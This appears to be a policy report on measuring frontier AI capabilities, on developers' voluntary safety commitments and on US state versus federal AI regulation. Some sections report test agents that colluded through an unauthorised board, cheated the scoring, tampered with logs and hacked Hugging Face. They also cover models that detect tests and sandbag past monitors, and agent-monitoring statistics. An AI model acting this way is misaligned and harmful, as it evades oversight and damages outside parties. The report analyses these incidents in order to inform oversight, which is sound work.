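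The last figure is very uncertain, with METR's interval for Opus 4.6 running from 5 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled about every four months. At that rate, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to locate the limit of its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

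Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. Having three people attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 24,000 hours and cost $3.6 million at $150 an hour. If the trend continued, models would go from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones in a little over a year, and METR would then need a new set.

METR added some much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

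Critics think the tasks are the bigger problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A program can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other agents. METR acknowledges most of this and has found that agents do worse on messier work. It also thinks an expert who already knows the project would probably take less time than its figures indicate, so a "2-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a new hire.

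Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. The trend is still useful for comparing successive models, at least while the tasks are hard enough.

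### Tests of research judgment

A model that can write any program someone describes may still be poor at deciding which programs are worth writing. This matters for automating AI research, because a system that could build its own successor would have to choose its own experiments.

METR compared what people and AI models spend to achieve the same improvement. The trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. METR estimated that an AI is better value than a person only below a certain budget,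 which ranges from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model. Improvements were hard to find because people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

The November update supports this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

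These results are decent evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme alone, but they are much less reassuring about cyberattacks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer, so a model with poor research judgement could still be excellent at hacking.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A model can speed up research without working alone, and testing the model by itself cannot measure how much faster a whole company is working. METR tried to measure this by working with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

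Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In the resulting report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

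The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's capability index, which Kaplan used in his reply to Pachocki. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate of this ratio, which left out the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the only change was one jump at Mythos.

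METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses how uncertain this is. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

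The doubling could be an overestimate, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be an underestimate if Anthropic is automating more of its research over time. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in this finding.

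Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in informal polls. Users of its best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for an experiment to finish.

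There are other reasons to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and real gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also tried to measure the effect directly in a controlled trial with software developers, but the result for its 47 new recruits was too close to zero to tell whether AI helped them at all. METR thinks the developers and tasks that benefit most may be missing from the experiment, so it is redesigning the study.

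### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The published report contains only a fraction of the roughly 100 pages METR sent Anthropic, which removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data.

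Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). It is fair to keep the evidence from the public for these reasons, but a government inspector or a licensed verifier bound to confidentiality should still be able to see it.

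METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also been willing to disagree with a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its low estimate of the risk from automated research, partly because the estimate relied on a small staff survey with questions that were too coarse.

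In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR, which had also read a private version of the August report, thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

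If METR is right about the threshold, the public learned of the crossing about 16 weeks after it happened. Anthropic trained further models in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected such a large acceleration. Even specialists who follow the field closely from outside had therefore underestimated it.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any of the measured areas.

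The figure comes from Anthropic's internal records. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* explains that the company sampled 20% of activity each week in July and that an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. Claude was in effect grading its own contribution, so an outside evaluator should at least regrade a sample.

A share of tasks is also different from a gain in speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before:

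speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

That is much less than the doubling METR estimated. Both findings can be true only if most of the gain comes from Claude helping people with the other 74%, as Anthropic's staff told METR.

Anthropic also described how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in a month with a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. These figures show how much the company depends on automatic monitoring, but they don't include how many harmful actions the monitors missed, which is the most important number.

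Companies could also help show whether people are losing control of automated research by reporting how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of salaries, and how often AI systems try to get around oversight. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

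### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence of dangerous autonomy came from an accident in July 2026, when some agents attacked a real company while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI described the incident in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and in its own report, according to Willison (2026). It also let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

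According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised message board from July 7 to 13. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They also coordinated the hack of Hugging Face over several days.

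The agents did not all behave alike. A reader's comment under the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised another's conduct as malicious and refused to take part. A test of a single agent might therefore have found good or bad behaviour, depending on the agent.

### What earlier tests had shown

In the months before the break-in, METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave a general warning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

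That was a good warning, but it did not identify a company, date or victim, and it gave nobody a specific reason to stop OpenAI's test. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, still titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The usual tests were also poorly suited to finding this behaviour. METR's original time-horizon tasks did not involve other agents, so they could not show what 1,200 agents would do together. Hacking tests measure ability, so they could not show whether the agents would attack a system without being asked to. OpenAI's framework had no autonomy threshold that an earlier result could have crossed.

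METR has since urged independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It says investigators should establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. This could take weeks or months and would need far more access than six days allowed.

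### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Breaking into a test network shows that a model can breach that network, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. METR chooses the software around a model after testing options on a small set of practice tasks, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. A criminal or a company's own researchers could spend months finding software and instructions that work better.

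Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even with good tools. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 test runs without once trying to escape. If its true rate of attempts were 0.3% per run, it would still get through all of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

So testers could not confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 30,000 agents each doing one comparable job would make about 90 attempts. Ruling out an average of more than one attempt would take about 90,000 clean runs.

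The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models increasingly tell the two apart, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In 2025 evaluators could look for this in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. That method has since become much less reliable, at least for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI asked that model to underperform on purpose, its monitor missed most of the underperformance.

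### What would make measurement good enough for law

A useful test should predict what happens outside the test. Before a company starts using a new model, evaluators could publish forecasts of, for example, how often its agents will trigger alarms or how much it will speed up research. Three months later, they could compare the forecasts with the company's records. If the forecasts were usually close, a legislature would have good reason to trust the next forecast.

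Evaluators should also know how often they miss dangerous abilities. A developer could train several models to hide such an ability, mix them with ordinary models and ask an outside team to identify the altered ones. A team that found 19 out of 20 would deserve much more confidence than one that found 11. However, a model that learned on its own to hide an ability might be harder to catch. Two teams with the same access should also reach similar conclusions, but nobody can check whether this holds for METR's work at Anthropic while the main evidence is secret.

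Results also have to arrive in time. METR's assessment took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes but not a 60-day one.

How good the measurements must be depends on their legal use. A duty to report or to admit evaluators can rest on the rough evidence that exists now, because a false alarm does fairly little harm. A decision to shut down a company's best model needs stronger evidence. The burden of proof also matters, because weak tests favour the developer if officials must prove danger before they can act, but are a reason to wait if the developer must show that a model is safe enough before using it.

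## Whether developers keep commitments that no one enforces

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model still has to choose to act on the finding. California can fine a large developer for ignoring its own published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework first. Most other promises have no legal force. Since 2023 the leading companies have voluntarily taken some expensive precautions, but Anthropic, whose changes are the best documented, has also loosened promises as they came closer to restricting it.

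### Promises kept

In July 2025 OpenAI turned on its safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT Agent, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the model got four out of ten questions right on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May.

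A company can switch on a safeguard without making sure that it keeps working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders relying on its promise could not have found the gap.

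Companies have also held models back. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that by delaying Mythos from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In August the company said it did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from release protects the public from misuse, but does much less to reduce the risks of automated research if staff can still use the model.

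Some of the restraint developers have shown was not voluntary. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that when OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June, Sam Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". The limited release is therefore evidence of the government's influence more than of OpenAI's self-restraint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's choices were costly, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in some cases.

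Developers have a fairly good record of giving outside evaluators access, but they still decide what the public learns. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the critique by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. When METR got much deeper access that autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

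Anthropic has met some deadlines too. Its second Risk Report came out about six months after the first, as its policy requires. It also planned to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic finished the system on October 6.

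### Promises changed, missed or never carried out

By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had still not published a safety policy about 19 months after the summit. xAI did publish one, but Transformer reports that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information. Testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents.

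Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is minor and matters less than the company's response, which was to double the interval between tests.

The table compares that change with two others. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a numbered set of safeguards. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to need ASL-3.

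| Subject | Old commitment | New commitment | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the next level | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (2023) | General capability thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023 (2025) | The 2023 policy was "outdated", and the levels now refer to sets of safeguards |
| Time between tests | Three months (2023) | Six months (2024) | To avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" |
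| Models past a threshold | Deploy only if "we have implemented the ASL-3 Required Safeguards" (2025) | Stricter industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following" alone (2026) | Stopping alone would not make the world safer while competitors continued |

When Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* revealed that the company had removed a promise about ASL-4. Anthropic's main version history omitted the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

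The 2026 change was the most important because it removed a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic published the new version on February 24. Two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling out its old threshold for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic dropped the commitment when it was most likely to start constraining development, though the timing doesn't prove a motive.

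Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the change in advance. He still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky is right about the wording, but a promise that a company can cancel once it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection when they need it most.

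Anthropic's record may look worse than its competitors' partly because it dates its revisions and admits its mistakes. A company that publishes a vague policy and no history of changes is much harder to catch breaking a commitment.

Anthropic has also written a separate document for California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, the safety campaigner who criticised its draft bill, complains that this document is weaker than the company's better-known main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use, according to Mowshowitz. If the state enforces only the separate document, Anthropic could break the main policy without risking a fine.

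### What happened when Anthropic met its acceleration threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. It would respond with new security protections before rolling out such a model, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. The threshold is now a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's account of the threshold changed over three months:

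| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Early signs pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models |

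METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not reached the threshold by July 15. After METR published its findings on November 5, its researcher Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic agreed five days later, but based its conclusion on forecasts that outsiders cannot examine.

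Relying on forecasts is sensible, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic's disclosure of the decision is more awkward, because it appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the voluntary policy did. The news could also have attracted investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes AI that improves itself as the core of the company's business plan.

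At first Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On November 30 Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, paused general release of new ones, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

At least part of this response came before the decision. Tech Trenches points out that the October 26 prospectus already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. The same worries may have led to both, but the decision did not cause the delay. The policy did not clearly require a delay either, since it requires one only if Anthropic is well ahead or its rivals have contained the risk first.

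According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned that by the time it reached this point, it would have made its models much harder to steal and would be monitoring all its AI development. It was still delaying training to improve its security, which suggests that it had not finished making its models harder to steal.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. In November Anthropic instead acknowledged meeting the threshold, which counts in its favour. But this was easier to acknowledge than it would have been under a policy that required the company to stop.

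### Studies that grade companies

METR compared the twelve published policies by checking each for nine elements. All twelve describe how the company may update the policy, but only seven include testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities. The comparison is useful for finding gaps in the written policies, but it counts strict and vague conditions equally and doesn't check whether companies followed them.

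SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published broader assessments in July 2025. According to Transformer, they found a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety" at the top companies and unacceptable risk management. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, and their findings predate the 2026 revisions.

A study of compliance would have to list each promise when a company made it and check it when it came due. It would also need a rule for revisions. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and withdraws three before they come due:

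- counting only the promises still in force: 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 86% kept
- counting all the original promises: 6 ÷ 10 = 60% kept

The first figure measures whether the company follows its current policy. The second is more relevant to a legislator deciding whether to rely on that policy for several years. In either figure, a late report and a dangerous release would count equally as failures unless the researchers weighted them differently.

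### Why competition makes promises hard to keep

Suppose companies A and B have both promised to delay a new model until its safeguards work. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, counting both its profits and its share of the danger, with A's score first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

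If developer B keeps its promise, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 2, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept their promises.

Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company with bills this large can't easily give up several months of sales.

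Suppose that breaking a promise also takes *p* points from a company, through lost staff and customers, lawsuits or angry investors. Breaking it then scores 4 − *p* or 2 − *p*, and keeping it is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. Whether voluntary commitments work depends largely on how big that penalty is.

Amodei thinks competition for recruits influences developers more than people assume. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may just name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Current staff can also make a broken promise more damaging to a company if they find out about it. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the channels through which employees can report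 breaches of its policy and added an informal way to ask about possible breaches.

Investors could press a developer to keep its commitments or to drop them. They can sue over a misleading prospectus, but they also lose money when a company holds back a product. Under the structure in Anthropic's prospectus, its seven founders would together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside shareholders would struggle to force the company to do either.

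Lawsuits can add to the penalty, but mostly after someone has been hurt. Amodei himself wants regulation as well as liability, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

A promise to match a competitor can also change the outcome. If A and B could each reliably commit to doing whatever the other did, they would both get 3 or both get 2, so they would have good reason to choose 3. But each would have to know what the other was doing. Evaluators inside both companies could tell them, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access even if they have no power to stop anything.

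### What the next releases could show

Anthropic has said it will extend its pretraining delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic could address this objection by giving an evaluator its schedule and security goals now, and letting the evaluator publish whether Anthropic met the goals before training began.

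OpenAI's rewritten framework will be another test of whether developers keep voluntary commitments. If OpenAI keeps its promise to halt at fully automated AI research and makes the threshold easier to check, it will have strengthened that commitment shortly before it might have to honour it. If OpenAI replaces the halt with a promise to consider the risks, it will repeat what Anthropic did in February.

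The case for relying on companies' own frameworks would be much stronger if, over the next three or four major releases, they held models back while a rival was selling a comparable one, and outsiders confirmed the dates. They would also need to avoid changing their thresholds in the months before a model reached them. This record would still cover only the companies that took part, and at least eight of the Seoul signatories had not published a policy by the end of 2025.

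If companies keep revising thresholds as their models approach them, or delay releases mainly when a government asks, legislators should treat the companies' frameworks as statements of current plans and put the most important promises into law.

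## Whether states, nations or international bodies should set the rules

A promise written into law binds a company only where that law applies. Developers can release a model worldwide in minutes, and an AI agent in one country can break into a server in another, but a California inspector has no authority in Beijing. A state can usually legislate faster than Congress, and Congress faster than a conference of governments, but the faster bodies have authority over fewer developers.

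In the United States the argument is mostly about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

### The executive order against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order instead, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one puts pressure on states in other ways:

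- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance for regulating commerce outside the state.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
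- The FTC explains when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers draft a preemption statute for Congress, which must leave alone state laws on child safety and on the state's own use of AI.

The order's main example of a law it objects to is a Colorado act on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department must also look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and a hostile reading of that instruction could cover California's SB 53.

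The legal disputes have produced few results so far. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, and the FTC's statement was still only a proposal in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law. In a separate case, a federal court refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

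Political pressure has worked better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia told NPR that he got no explanation (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

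### What the federal bills would override

Only Congress can settle the matter for the whole country. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed preemption twice, and Trahan has since outlined a third version:

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier Act (as introduced in July) | Trahan's revision (November outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | How developers build AI models, up to deployment | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, where they concern catastrophic risk | The same areas, but only if the state law protects people less than the federal one |
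| What states would keep | General laws, lawsuits under common law, rules on using AI | General laws, rules on using AI, protection of minors, the state's own use of AI | Any more protective law |
| Expiry | After three years | None | Full text not released |

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the June version of the bill. DLA Piper concluded that this version could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the Illinois law and others like it would survive. But according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said they would be "federalized".

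Section 9 of the Frontier Act is narrower, but its wording is ambiguous. It stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A court would have to decide what "new" means. If it means created after the act, SB 53 survives, but the sponsors evidently mean something else, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

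The second problem is a gap in coverage. Section 9 shields anyone who builds an AI model, but the bill's own duties start at 10^26 operations. Company A, the invented company from the comparison of coverage rules, earns $10 billion a year and has never trained a model above 8 × 10^25 operations. The bill would impose no duties on it, and a state could not newly require it to publish a safety plan.

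The third concerns timing. Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and verifiers would start work much later, but section 9 would override state laws without requiring either to happen first. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready (Capitol Releases).

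States would still keep some power. All three areas concern information and outside checks, so a state could arguably still require precautions, such as keeping test agents off other companies' networks. OpenAI asked California for roughly this kind of duty after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer would object that section 9 protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on how developers train and test models. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act, but not while the US attorney general was suing over the same violation.

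### One national rule, or states first

Obernolte and Trahan argue that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so people's protection should not depend on where they live. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), adds that conflicting definitions and duties cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state.

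CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and legislatures enacted 131 of these in 2025. The frontier laws are a poor example of a patchwork, because New York copied California's main definitions almost word for word and the heaviest duties fall on companies earning over $500 million a year. The better argument for a national rule is that states have no intelligence agencies and cannot negotiate with China.

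The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that states see problems first and can change course quickly. New York improved on California's reporting deadline within months, and Illinois added audits, which is decent evidence for her claim.

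The two sides disagree less about frontier models than they seem to. At a debate on December 1, Fiefia said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, would welcome a strong federal law but wants states to keep their powers until one exists. Both oppose giving up state law in exchange for a weak federal law or none at all.

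### After the November elections

The Democrats' victory has moved the House towards the states' position. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", the version in the table's last column. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. States may well act first again. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and took full control of six more state governments.

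A federal floor would be difficult to apply when a state law is stricter in some respects and weaker in others. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours but includes near misses. Congress could avoid years of litigation by comparing laws provision by provision, or by naming an official to decide. A floor would also disappoint the industry, because states could still add different requirements.

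### China's approach

China has no single AI statute. Its regulators add narrow rules for particular technologies and risks to existing cybersecurity and data law, a method that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI are the binding rules that apply most directly to general-purpose models. Developers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the government. This gives the Chinese government a check before release that the US federal government lacks, but officials designed it mainly to control content and data. The measures also exempt developers that offer nothing to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

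In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued opinions on how to develop and use AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls these opinions the first systematic treatment of agents as something separate from language models. More detailed measures on agents, AI ethics and human-like AI followed in July, according to Zhao in *China's new AI rules*.

Loss of control appears mostly in guidance. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it sorted risks more finely than the first version and introduced principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework as evidence that Chinese experts and policy advisers were increasingly worried about loss of control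 and the abuse of open-source models. On September 14, 2026, TC260 replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0, which has a dedicated framework for managing risks from agents.

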